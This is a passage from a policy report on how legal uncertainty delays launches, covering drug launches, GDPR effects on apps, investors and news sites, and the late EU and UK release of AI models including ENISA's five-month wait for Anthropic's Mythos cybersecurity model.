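Cockburn and colleagues found that a drug's chance of launching in a country fell with each year after its first sale elsewhere. If firms had been waiting to learn how profitable the country would be, that chance should have risen as they learned more, so the researchers concluded that learning about markets played little part in the delays. The value of waiting that economists find in factory investment and trade may therefore explain only a small share of drug delays. But the chance would also have fallen if firms launched the most promising drugs early and left the others behind.

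A reform meant to widen access can add uncertainty. Kyle, Corus and Tanndal (2023) argued in *The economics of new product launches and access to pharmaceutical products* that the European Commission's proposed changes to its drug rules would leave firms less sure how long they could sell without competition. They also expected the changes in bargaining power to favour large, established companies.

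### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The largest measured delays in medicine come from price rules, which have no counterpart in AI. Governments do not set the price of a Claude subscription or make a developer negotiate before a hospital can buy one, so we can't use the 25% and 80% estimates to judge the effect of the AI Act or the GDPR. The spillover result is more useful because it shows firms giving up profitable sales in small countries to protect larger sales elsewhere, and a developer that fears setting a precedent might do the same.

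Drug firms also need approval before they sell a drug. Once a drug is approved, the firm can be fairly confident that selling it is lawful, and anyone can measure how long approval took. The AI Act requires no such approval, so developers must judge for themselves whether a release is lawful, and they may still be fined afterward. If a developer decides to wait, there is no application date from which to measure the delay, which makes it much harder to attribute to regulation than a late drug approval.

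Rules that apply after a product is sold don't have to slow firms down. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied US medical devices after the FDA relaxed its review of them. More firms entered the market, innovation increased and the prices of medical procedures fell, while severe harm to patients did not become more common. Rogers argues that safety standards and the threat of lawsuits partly replaced review before sale. However, the results were best for mature technologies, and frontier AI is not yet mature.

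An AI developer also loses more of its product's value by waiting. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and a drug's development and approval typically take about 10 of those years, so a year's delay loses roughly a tenth of the protected sales. The same delay could use up a frontier model's entire head start. AI developers will therefore probably be less willing than drug firms to wait for a small gain in certainty.

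A slightly later release of an AI model in the EU than in Britain is weak evidence of legal doubt. If their laws were equally clear, the EU's larger market should mean that it seldom gets a model later, but the drug data suggest that market size has only a small effect. A 10% larger population shortened the wait for a drug by only about 1.2%. At that rate, the EU's population, more than six times Britain's, would shorten the wait by about a fifth. A modest difference in other costs, such as translation or support staff, could cancel that advantage.

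Some gap in access between the United States and Europe would probably exist without regulation. Danzon and colleagues found that drug firms launched sooner in their home country, even after allowing for price, market size and other national differences. They suggest that a firm knows its home regulator better, may receive friendlier treatment and would face more anger at home if it launched late. Most frontier AI developers are American, so a delay in Europe is evidence of the effect of European law only if it is longer than this home advantage would explain.

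Delays in access to defensive AI differ from delays in access to drugs because attackers can exploit them. A patient who waits a year for a cancer drug loses a year of treatment, but while defenders wait for a model, an attacker who has an equally capable one can use it to find flaws in their systems. Estimates of the harm late drugs do to patients therefore can't be scaled up to estimate the harm from late defensive access. However, delay can do less harm in security than in medicine, because repairs spread more easily than drugs. People in Portugal can protect their computers with a patch written in California, but few patients there can get a drug that isn't sold in the country.

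## What happened to market entry and exit under the GDPR

Drug firms mostly know the rules before they launch, but companies around the world had to respond to the GDPR while its meaning was still partly unclear. The EU adopted the law in April 2016 and gave firms two years to prepare. It took effect on 25 May 2018 for everyone at once, including foreign firms that served people in the EU, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever was higher. The law covered foreign websites that "targeted" people in the EU, but the European Data Protection Board did not clarify that word until November 2018. American publishers also did not know which methods of recording a reader's consent would satisfy regulators.

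Economists treat the GDPR as a natural experiment because it took effect on a single date. Ideally, they would also have a control group of firms that the law did not affect. But *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that even sites with audiences outside the EU cut their links to third-party technology suppliers. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a literature review, lists the missing control group among the main difficulties. Enforcement also varied, and the law changed what researchers could observe, since a visitor who refuses tracking may not appear in a site's statistics.

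### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but about 600,000 disappeared around the time the law took effect. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a third of them within a year. The apps that left accounted for only 3.3% of use, and their developers had seldom updated them, so most users would hardly have noticed.

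The number of new apps fell by 47%, which probably mattered more than the exits. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, the law would mainly have stopped the weak ones, and use of new apps would have fallen much less than their number. But use fell by 45%, and Janßen and colleagues concluded that the law had prevented successful apps nearly as much as unsuccessful ones. They estimated that this would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%, or by 17.5% if developers can foresee success to a small degree. Neither estimate includes the value of better privacy.

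Google may have removed many of the missing apps itself. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was then carrying out the first large purge of outdated and copied apps in its store's history. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, which looks more like one company's decision than thousands of developers acting together. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, compared with 8% before it.

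In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with between 38% and 50% of apps from developers in six other countries, including India, Japan and Russia. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the law affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide purge by Google would have produced the same pattern. They also found that 29.7% of apps that asked for sensitive data, such as a phone's location or contacts, left within a quarter, against 15.6% of the rest. Google was removing apps that took such data without a privacy policy, so its removals could also explain this difference. Even among the apps that didn't ask for sensitive data, which a privacy law should affect least, the exit rate was about four times the normal rate.

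The purge is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, because their number also halved in Apple's store. That fall began before the GDPR took effect, however. Developers could have been anticipating the law, but they hardly discussed it on their online forums until early 2018. The law probably caused part of the 47% fall, but the data can't show how much.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed about 650 German app developers in October 2019. Because of the GDPR, 13.7% had withdrawn an app temporarily, 6.5% had deleted one for good and 8.6% had prepared an app but not launched it. Administrative burdens troubled 86%, and 37% said they knew too little about the law's details. One developer had removed several small apps partly "because of the uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate permanent exits.

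### Investors held back too

Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in European technology ventures with investment in the United States and elsewhere in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021). After the law took effect in May 2018, the number of deals and the amount invested in European ventures fell relative to the others. The effect was strongest for new firms, firms that relied on data and firms that sold to consumers. The law's adoption in 2016 had a much smaller effect, so investors seem to have reacted mainly once regulators could impose fines.

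The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), a think tank's summary of the first draft, reported 18% fewer deals and more than 50% less money invested. AdExchanger, a trade publication, put the fall in money invested at 36% when the final version appeared.

*GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2019) found that the law affected venture investment more when the lead investor and the venture were not in the same state or union. A follow-up covering nearly 100,000 deals found that US investors put 13% less into European ventures after the law, according to ITIF (2025). Local investors may have understood the new law better, much as drug firms seem to know their home regulator better. But investors would also have paid less for firms whose costs had definitely risen, and the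 deal data can't separate that motive from uncertainty about the law.

### Websites that stayed and dropped suppliers

Most established websites could reduce their legal risk more cheaply by dropping some of their outside suppliers than by leaving Europe. These suppliers place advertisements, count visitors and host videos, and they often receive visitors' personal data. A site that dropped some of them could keep its European readers.

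Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, counted the suppliers used by more than 27,000 leading websites. They scanned the sites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made the visits appear to come from France. The average site used 14.5 suppliers just before the law took effect and 12.4 a week later. About three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, although firms had known the date for two years.

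| Type of supplier | Suppliers per site before the law | Change after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.5 | −14.4% | +0.3% |
| Advertising | 4.4 | −24.1% | −6.3% |
| Hosting | 1.8 | −9.7% | +5.0% |
| Social media | 0.8 | −11.5% | −3.2% |
| Privacy compliance | 0.02 | +22.9% | +123.6% |

Google and Facebook lost customers, but their smaller competitors lost proportionally more. Sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Market concentration rose by 17% on a standard measure, the sum of the squares of each supplier's market share. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may have considered the largest suppliers better or legally safer.

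Sites with few EU visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as sites whose visitors came mostly from the EU. Johnson and colleagues suspect the fines were responsible. A site with 5% of its visitors in the EU risks the same share of its worldwide revenue as one with 95%, but has much less to gain from serving EU visitors. This supports the earlier calculation that a fine based on worldwide revenue matters most for a product that earns little locally.

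The average number of suppliers per site had recovered by the end of 2018, mostly through new connections. Sites had restored only a third of the connections they cut in the first week, so a supplier that lost a customer usually didn't get it back that year. No regulator fined a company over these practices until December 2020, when France's regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Johnson and colleagues think the lack of enforcement may have encouraged sites to add suppliers again. Sites cut suppliers once more around a French enforcement deadline in spring 2021, which fits that explanation. The number of suppliers had been growing by about 6% a year before the law, so some of the recovery would have happened anyway.

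### News sites that shut Europeans out

Only 42 of those 27,000 leading websites blocked European visitors, but blocking was far more common among American newspapers. Fortune's *Blocking 500 Million Users Is Easier Than Complying With GDPR* (2018) reported that visitors from most European countries could not open the Los Angeles Times or the Chicago Tribune on 25 May 2018. By August, a list of blocked sites started by Joseph O'Connor, a self-described "rogue archivist", had 1,071 entries, according to TechRadar's *Over 1,000 US news sites still unavailable in EU following GDPR*. Nieman Lab's *More than 1,000 U.S. News Sites Are Still Unavailable in Europe* reported that about a third of the 100 largest US newspapers were blocking Europe.

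These thousand blocks came from a much smaller number of decisions. *Forbidden fruit or soured grapes* (Thurman, Sly and colleagues, 2022) notes that a newspaper's size seemed to have little to do with whether it blocked Europeans, whereas its owner mattered a great deal. All the newspaper sites of Tribune Publishing, New Media Investment Group and Lee Enterprises blocked them, while those of McClatchy and Advance Publications did not. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, found that most of the affected sites it checked shared hosting platforms that had probably set up the block for all their customers.

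Many blocks lasted for years. In May 2019, 42% of US news sites still blocked Europeans and another 9% offered them a limited service (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Over 40 per cent of US news sites are still blocked*, 2019). By October 2021, nine of the ten American newspapers with the largest circulation were open to Europeans. The exception was Newsday, from Long Island (Poynter, 2021).

Sites that had blocked or restricted European visitors had fewer readers after they fully reopened. Thurman and colleagues compared British visitors, who were also subject to the GDPR, with Canadian visitors to the same sites and with visitors to American sites that had never blocked anyone. The restrictions lasted 6 to 28 months, and after they ended, the sites' monthly visitors were 44% to 61% below the earlier level. A general decline in the market explained only part of this drop. USA Today, which had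 offered Europeans a reduced site instead of blocking them, also lost visitors, but those who remained read more than before once the full site returned.

European publishers had no home market outside the EU to fall back on, and they seem to have adapted. Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2026), in *Does privacy regulation harm content providers*, followed news and media sites in the EU and the United States over several years. They found no difference in survival rates, and the European sites kept producing content and engaging readers about as well as the American ones. Some of the American sites also had to comply with the GDPR for their European visitors, which could hide a modest effect. But if the law had forced many publishers to close, the comparison would probably have shown it.

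This result is consistent with the thousand blocked sites, because a newspaper in Illinois can block European readers and easily stay in business. It also explains why Johnson's review could conclude that the literature had "largely—though not universally—documented harms to firms". The harm a study finds depends on which firms it follows and whether it counts closures, lost suppliers, lost investment or lost readers.

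### Caution, cost and dependence on personal data

A firm might have left Europe because its product was no longer profitable there, because its business depended on using personal data in ways the GDPR restricted, or because it did not know whether staying would be lawful. Only the last counts as withholding under compliance uncertainty, though it often occurs alongside the first.

Most of the abandoned apps probably left because they were no longer profitable. An app with few users and no recent updates is not worth a day's work on a privacy policy, even if its developer knows what the law requires. Lee Enterprises gave a similar reason for blocking European visitors. A spokesman called its European traffic "de minimis", or too small to matter, and said it had no plans to comply (Reints, 2018). Clearer rules would not have changed this decision much, unless they had shown that the company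 did not have to do anything to comply.

Departures by firms that depended on restricted uses of data are harder to find. Almost all the surveyed developers who sold data to third parties reported lower revenue, but only about 1% of surveyed developers with any revenue earned it this way. The largest web supplier to disappear completely from sites with mostly EU visitors had been on only 101 of them. The GDPR allows advertising that tracks people across websites if they consent, so most of these businesses could continue in a reduced form, and the closures that did occur were an intended effect of the law.

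The clearest cases of legal caution are firms that left and later returned under the same law. Instapaper, a service for saving articles to read later, blocked Europeans in May 2018 and reopened to them a little over two months later. According to Adams's *US Websites Blocking EU Users in Wake of GDPR*, Tronc, the owner of the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune, told blocked readers that it was still looking for technical ways to comply. Twice as many app developers temporarily withdrew an app as deleted one. Those who withdrew temporarily may also have acted out of legal caution, although some of them simply needed time to comply.

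The publisher of the entertainment site Topix said that Europe was not a big enough market to justify taking unknown risks. The site might have stayed open in Europe if either the market had been larger or the risks had been known.

### What carries over to AI developers

Most of the firms that left Europe entirely earned little there, and they were usually but not always small. The largest technology companies stayed and increased their market share. The leading AI developers resemble them in size and European revenue, so the GDPR's history gives little reason to expect them to leave the EU. But a programme for a few dozen European defenders would bring in little revenue, as European readers did for American local newspapers, so a large developer might sell its main product in Europe and still withhold the defensive one.

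Because so few developers build frontier AI, one firm's policy could also cut off a whole continent. When the Chicago Tribune blocked European readers in 2018, they could still read the New York Times. Defenders would have an alternative only if a second developer with a comparable model made a different choice.

The news blocks also suggest how long a cautious firm stays away. Instapaper's two-month absence would be tolerable for a defender, but the 6 to 28 months that Thurman and colleagues observed would use up most or all of the head start that Anthropic expected its model to have. That range also excludes sites that never came back. AI developers have stronger reasons than a newspaper to return quickly, because their product loses value faster and their European customers pay more. But a news site already existed when the GDPR took effect, and its owner knew what its European readers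 were worth. The developer of a new model has to guess, and the fall in new apps suggests that wrong guesses can deprive users of valuable products without anyone noticing.

Guidance alone did not bring the newspapers back. The November 2018 guidance on "targeting" should have reassured a local American paper with a few accidental European readers, yet two fifths of US news sites were still blocking six months later. This is a rough test, because nobody seems to have counted the sites in the same way before and after the guidance. But a publisher that earns nothing in Europe has no reason to pay a lawyer to read European guidance. By contrast, the FDA's guidelines for medical devices helped firms that had already decided to enter the market.

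Suppliers' recovery during 2018 suggests that enforcement also mattered. The law had not changed, but websites could see that regulators were not issuing fines. AI developers may likewise learn how the AI Act will be enforced from the first cases the Commission brings or chooses not to bring. That kind of reassurance comes slowly and one large fine can undo it, so a regulator that wants defenders to have a model within weeks would do better to tell its developer directly how it will treat the release.

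## Which AI models reached the EU and UK late, and why

No register lists the AI models that developers have held back. The closest substitute is the dataset behind *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. They recorded whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or not at all, and searched public sources for the most likely reason.

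The GDPR took effect a month before the dataset begins, so the researchers could not compare releases before and after the law the way the studies of apps and websites did. They instead inferred its effect from differences between markets and the public record of each case.

### How many models arrived late

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases late or missing, all four firms | 11% | 7% |
| Releases late or missing, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |
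| Delay to the top-ranked model | 71 days, once | none |

The last row uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one ranking. The top-ranked model was never delayed in Britain.

The researchers count 68 delays and non-releases. This total almost certainly adds the EU and UK cases together, counting a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. On that basis, the four firms had 750 chances to release a model on time in one of the two markets, and they did so 91% of the time.

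The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine seem to have had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The other three have no stated main cause, perhaps because the public evidence favoured neither explanation.

The researchers would have to be wrong about 22 of the 56 before regulation accounted for only half of the cases. That is a wide margin, but some of the cases are not independent. One decision by Meta in 2024 covered a whole series of models, so misreading one motive could change several cases at once.

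The percentages also give a minor model the same weight as a flagship, and a ten-week delay the same weight as a model that never arrived.

### Data protection and the AI Act

Data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data, appears to have been the main regulatory barrier. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other regulation had delayed a release. This is partly because the GDPR applied throughout the eight years studied, while the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months, when the Commission could not yet impose fines.

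The GDPR also requires a chatbot's developer to have a legal basis for using the personal data in its training text, and another for processing what users type into the finished product.

Firms and journalists sometimes blame the AI Act for delays, but one case shows how hard such explanations are to check. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI launched a new voice feature for ChatGPT but left out the EU. Press reports cited the Act's ban on AI that infers people's emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) replied that this ban covers only workplaces and schools, which made its connection to the feature unclear. The ban was also not due to apply until February 2025. On 22 October, OpenAI announced that it would release the feature across the EU, although the law had not changed. Its lawyers may have resolved a real doubt within a few weeks, or the company may have needed the time for something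 else.

The voice feature fits a wider pattern in which image, audio and live video products faced greater barriers than text. A photograph or recording often identifies someone by itself. A developer can remove many names and addresses from text, but removing the faces from a collection of portraits would leave little usable data. Pictures can also reveal a person's health, ethnicity or religion, which the GDPR protects more strictly, and show bystanders and children who never posted anything. Similar problems arise when people use the product. For example, Meta planned to put its image-reading models into smart glasses, which would film whoever the wearer looked at.

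Commercial causes may explain some of this pattern too. Generating video takes far more computing power than generating text, so a developer short of chips has a reason to launch in fewer countries first.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, which gave developers an early warning of how a European regulator might act. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing it, so OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and told the authority it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

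A later judgment by the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the violations that the Garante alleged, including failing to report a data breach on 20 March 2023, failing to identify a legal ground for training before it began, having an inadequate privacy policy and failing to check users' ages. The Garante gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet its conditions, and ANSA (2023) reported that it would lift the restriction only once OpenAI had done so. OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April, after about four weeks.

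ChatGPT was already available in Italy, so this was an interruption rather than a late release, but its cause is unusually clear because the order and the block came within days of each other. OpenAI could fix the privacy notice and the age check in a month. The question about training was much harder to resolve, and it applied to every developer whose model had learned from the web.

Three years later, the case had still not settled that question. In November 2024 the Garante decided to fine OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal ground, and it announced the fine in December (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final GDPR penalty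 of its kind in Europe. According to PPC Land, the court based its judgment almost entirely on a single procedural point, so developers got little guidance on whether their training had been lawful, though they could see that the most prominent attempt to fine a chatbot's developer had failed.

### Meta's multimodal Llama

Meta's Llama models are open-weight, so other firms can download them and run them on their own computers. In July 2024, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta would not offer its next multimodal Llama model, or later ones, in the EU. Multimodal models can work with images, audio or video as well as text. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It would still offer a larger text-only model there.

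This decision stemmed from a dispute over the GDPR. In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train future models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It said it had briefed EU regulators months earlier, addressed the little feedback they gave, and sent Europeans more than two billion notifications explaining how to opt out. In June it was ordered to pause training on EU data, and about two weeks later privacy regulators across the region sent it dozens of questions. Meta complained that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data.

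Meta also said that it would release the model in Britain, whose law is nearly identical, because it did not face the same uncertainty there. The case is still not a clear example of withholding under compliance uncertainty, because the pause applied to training on Europeans' posts, and Meta could have released a multimodal model trained without them, as it did with text. It may have thought images too risky whatever their source, and may also have hoped that a public refusal would make regulators act faster, which is the bargaining motive described earlier. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that the company had not said exactly what its concerns were.

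The Llama 3.2 licence terms exclude individuals domiciled in the EU, and companies with their principal place of business there, from using its multimodal models. Hugging Face, the website where most developers download open models, also blocked EU downloads, according to Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. But Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a company based elsewhere may build a product on these models, even with developers in its EU office, and sell it in the EU, so an American company could sell Germans a product containing a model that a German start-up could not use.

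Meta let other firms sell the model to Europeans, which would be odd if it believed that the model itself broke European privacy law. It may have done so because the terms shift much of the legal responsibility to those firms. The restriction limited European developers far more than European consumers.

Meta repeated the clause in Llama 3.3, although someone replying to ptrdvn's Hugging Face question, *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, said the 70-billion-parameter version was text-only. Meta also kept the clause in Llama 4, released in April 2025, four months after the European Data Protection Board gave such training its qualified approval. The company's FAQ still listed the restriction in August 2026. If doubt about training had been Meta's only reason, the Board's opinion should have led it to loosen the restriction somewhat, though a cautious lawyer could reasonably have found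 the opinion insufficient.

### The 71 days of Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, and Silicon Republic's *OpenAI challenger Anthropic launches Claude 3 chatbot suite* (2024) reported that it was available in 159 countries. Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called the launch a very big deal because no model had consistently beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on benchmarks in the year since its release. European developers could use Opus at once through the API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Everyone else in the EU had to wait until 14 May for the web app unless they disguised their location, although British users already had it.

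Data protection law plausibly explains the difference between the two routes. A business that builds a service on the API usually decides which personal data to send and answers to regulators for it. With a web app, Anthropic deals with the public directly and becomes the "data controller", the organisation responsible under the GDPR. The Decoder reported that when the app opened in Europe, Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy and made its Irish subsidiary the controller for users in the EU, Britain and Switzerland. heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* cites media reports that blamed data protection rules for the wait. In *OpenAI rival Anthropic launches chatbot Claude in Europe* (Davies, 2024), an Anthropic spokesperson praised the model's European language skills and safety features but gave no reason for the delay.

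The law is the better explanation for the European delay, though it probably does not explain all 71 days. As a young company, Anthropic may also have been opening one country at a time. It launched Claude in Canada, where the GDPR does not apply, only after the EU launch, and in Brazil later still. But in both countries the API arrived together with the app, and a company short of staff or computing power would have had little reason to give Europe one without the other.

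### Why the EU waited longer than Britain

The EU had about 15 more late or missing releases than Britain. Language may explain part of the difference, since a developer that has tested its model only in English can launch in Britain first. But the researchers found a mainly non-regulatory cause in only nine cases across both markets. Even if all nine were in the EU, they would explain only part of the difference, provided the researchers classified the other cases correctly.

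The researchers think the likely reason is that EU regulators enforced data protection law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. Italy's order and Meta's account both support this. Britain has one data protection authority, whereas in the EU Meta faced questions from across the region even though its lead regulator was Irish, and Italy acted on its own against OpenAI. British policy also tends to be more permissive. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes it as less cautious than the EU's but more willing than America's to address risks.

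Because the two laws are so similar, this comparison is the best evidence in the AI record that legal uncertainty delays releases, apart from the cost of complying with a known rule. It can't fully isolate uncertainty, since a regulator that enforces aggressively also raises the expected fine. Britain's 7% shows that clearer guidance did not remove the problem. Sora, for example, was initially unavailable in both markets.

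### How far the causes can be trusted

A firm's public explanation is often the only evidence of why a model came late, and it may be self-serving. The researchers therefore call their attributions tentative. Press coverage has been less careful. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* quotes John Lidiard, one of the researchers, as saying that European regulation, mainly the GDPR, "led" firms to delay some models.

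All four firms are American, and delays are measured from the US release, so a model can be late in Europe but never in the United States. Adding a European developer such as Mistral would probably reveal some releases that reached Europe first. It would also help to separate the effect of regulation from the habit of launching at home first, which is also common among drug firms.

Delays became less frequent over the eight years, and from January to May 2026 the four firms did not delay or withhold any public release in either market. The researchers suggest that this happened because the firms had grown from research groups into companies with compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how data protection applies. Both changes happened over the same years, so it is not possible to tell from the decline how much each contributed.

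Enforcement of the AI Act began on 2 August, after the period covered by the data. Figueiredo reported the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers. So far there are more signs of developers not fully complying than of developers withdrawing models. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, found 39 summaries and estimated that 20 more models should have had one. If the count is right, the developers of those 20 models kept them on the EU market and accepted some risk of a fine.

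The delay that made headlines after enforcement began involved a restricted model. Euronews reported on 10 September that the EU had finally gained access to Anthropic's most powerful system. Some public releases may also have been late without being reported, because the press seldom notices when a minor model arrives a few weeks late.

### What a late chatbot means for defenders

Security teams would have lost little from the 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus in the web app. They usually connect models to their own code and tools through the API, which was available in Europe from the first day. The wait mattered more to people who had only the web app, perhaps including volunteers who maintain open-source software.

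Source code is also text and contains far less personal data than photographs or recorded speech. The legal doubts that delayed image and video products should therefore seldom delay a tool that finds vulnerabilities, although security logs and intercepted emails do contain personal data.

This separation may not last. Llama 4 models handle images and text together, so Meta's doubts about images also kept EU companies from using the models to read code. Most frontier models now accept images, but Anthropic and OpenAI have still released theirs in the EU, so the problem has so far been largely limited to Meta.

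The 11% covers eight years of releases, most of them products for the general public, and the main obstacle was a law about personal data. It therefore does not measure the chance that a defensive model will reach the EU late. A model that can break into computers raises different concerns for its developer and the developer's government. In the spring of 2026, the four firms delayed none of their public models in Europe, but French and German companies were still waiting for Mythos Preview.

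## Why the EU's cybersecurity agency waited five months for Mythos

Outsiders know little about how individual French or German companies got into Project Glasswing. ENISA's wait is much better documented, because Commission officials answered reporters' questions about it from April to September. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and on 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing a newer version, Mythos 5. The wait was 156 days, or slightly less if ENISA began testing before the Commission confirmed it.

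| Stage | Days | State of the talks | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 1 June | 55 | Meetings, but no offer | Anthropic's small launch, then White House opposition to a larger programme |
| 1 to 12 June | 11 | Offer made, terms open | Arrangements for secure access |
| 12 June to 1 July | 19 | Mythos 5 switched off for nearly everyone | US export order |
| 1 July to 10 September | 71 | Terms open until the end | Unclear: the terms, US approval or both |

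### From the launch to the offer

By mid-April, Anthropic and the Commission were discussing cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). In early May, Anthropic declined to attend a European Parliament hearing, citing short notice. That month, thirty members of Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission to request access for ENISA, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

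On 11 May the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said there had been four or five meetings with Anthropic. According to Štandard's *Brussels Negotiates AI Access with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), these talks had not yet reached the question of access. But Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) reported that the Commission had been trying to get access for weeks. Perhaps the Commission kept asking for access while Anthropic would discuss only the risks, about which it provided a good deal of information.

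At the end of April, US officials told Anthropic that they opposed its plan to add about 70 organisations to the Mythos programme, which would have brought the total to about 120. They cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

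The White House objection probably covered the EU too. A Bloomberg report of 28 May, carried by the Miami Herald as *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, cited one anonymous source who expected any EU access to need US approval, and another who said Anthropic was urgently trying to expand access in Europe. Their accounts fit what happened next.

Commission officials visited Anthropic in San Francisco at the end of that week. Over the weekend of 30 and 31 May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Two days later, after consulting the US government for several weeks, it announced the extension to about 150 organisations. EU law had not changed that weekend, so the timing suggests that Washington's agreement had been missing. The Commission's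 visit may have helped, but it doesn't explain why organisations in Japan and New Zealand were admitted at the same time.

### From the offer to the first test

ENISA did not have a working account in early June, an agency official confirmed to reporters, and the EU still had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Anthropic and the EU were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported, citing the Financial Times. An agency that submits government code to a hosted model has good reason to ask who else could read it.

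The US order of 12 June therefore interrupted a negotiation. Early press reports listed ENISA among the users the order had cut off, but unless Anthropic had opened an account for it in the previous ten days, ENISA had only been promised access.

The US government let US organisations regain access first. On 27 June, Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) reported the first exceptions to its order. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored its public model, Fable 5, the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Nobody has published when Anthropic could again offer it to foreigners, so the order may have delayed ENISA for longer than the 19 days it was in force.

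The last 71 days are the longest stage and the hardest to explain. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, describes months of wrangling over the nature and scope of ENISA's access. The agreement allows only defensive use and excludes the latest version, Mythos 5.1. It came 39 days after the Commission gained the power to fine developers and demand access to their models. The Commission has not said whether that power made a difference, and Anthropic declined to comment.

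### The legal case for staying out of Europe

Several lawyers and commentators have argued that the AI Act gave Anthropic a reason to keep Mythos out of the EU. *Article 2* of the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. *Article 3* adds that the model must be supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", though supplying it for free can count.

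Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a model is placed on the market once it is available in the EU through an API, a cloud service or a copy on a customer's own machines, with no minimum number of customers. A preview limited to American companies would therefore stay outside the law, but giving a single French bank access could bring the model under it.

Anthropic had also signed the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. According to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, signatories must finish a full assessment of a model's systemic risks two weeks before placing it on the EU market, and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. For a preview with a handful of European users, that work and the legal risk could easily have outweighed the income.

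This argument is plausible for private companies, but it is much weaker for ENISA. Only the Commission can fine a provider under these rules, and it was asking Anthropic to give ENISA the model, so it was unlikely to punish the company for agreeing. In the earlier calculation, p was therefore close to zero. Anthropic might still have feared that supplying ENISA would count as placing the model on the market and so trigger other duties, such as reporting serious incidents. It could have argued that a free test by a public agency is not a commercial activity, but under the definition, supply can be commercial even when it is free.

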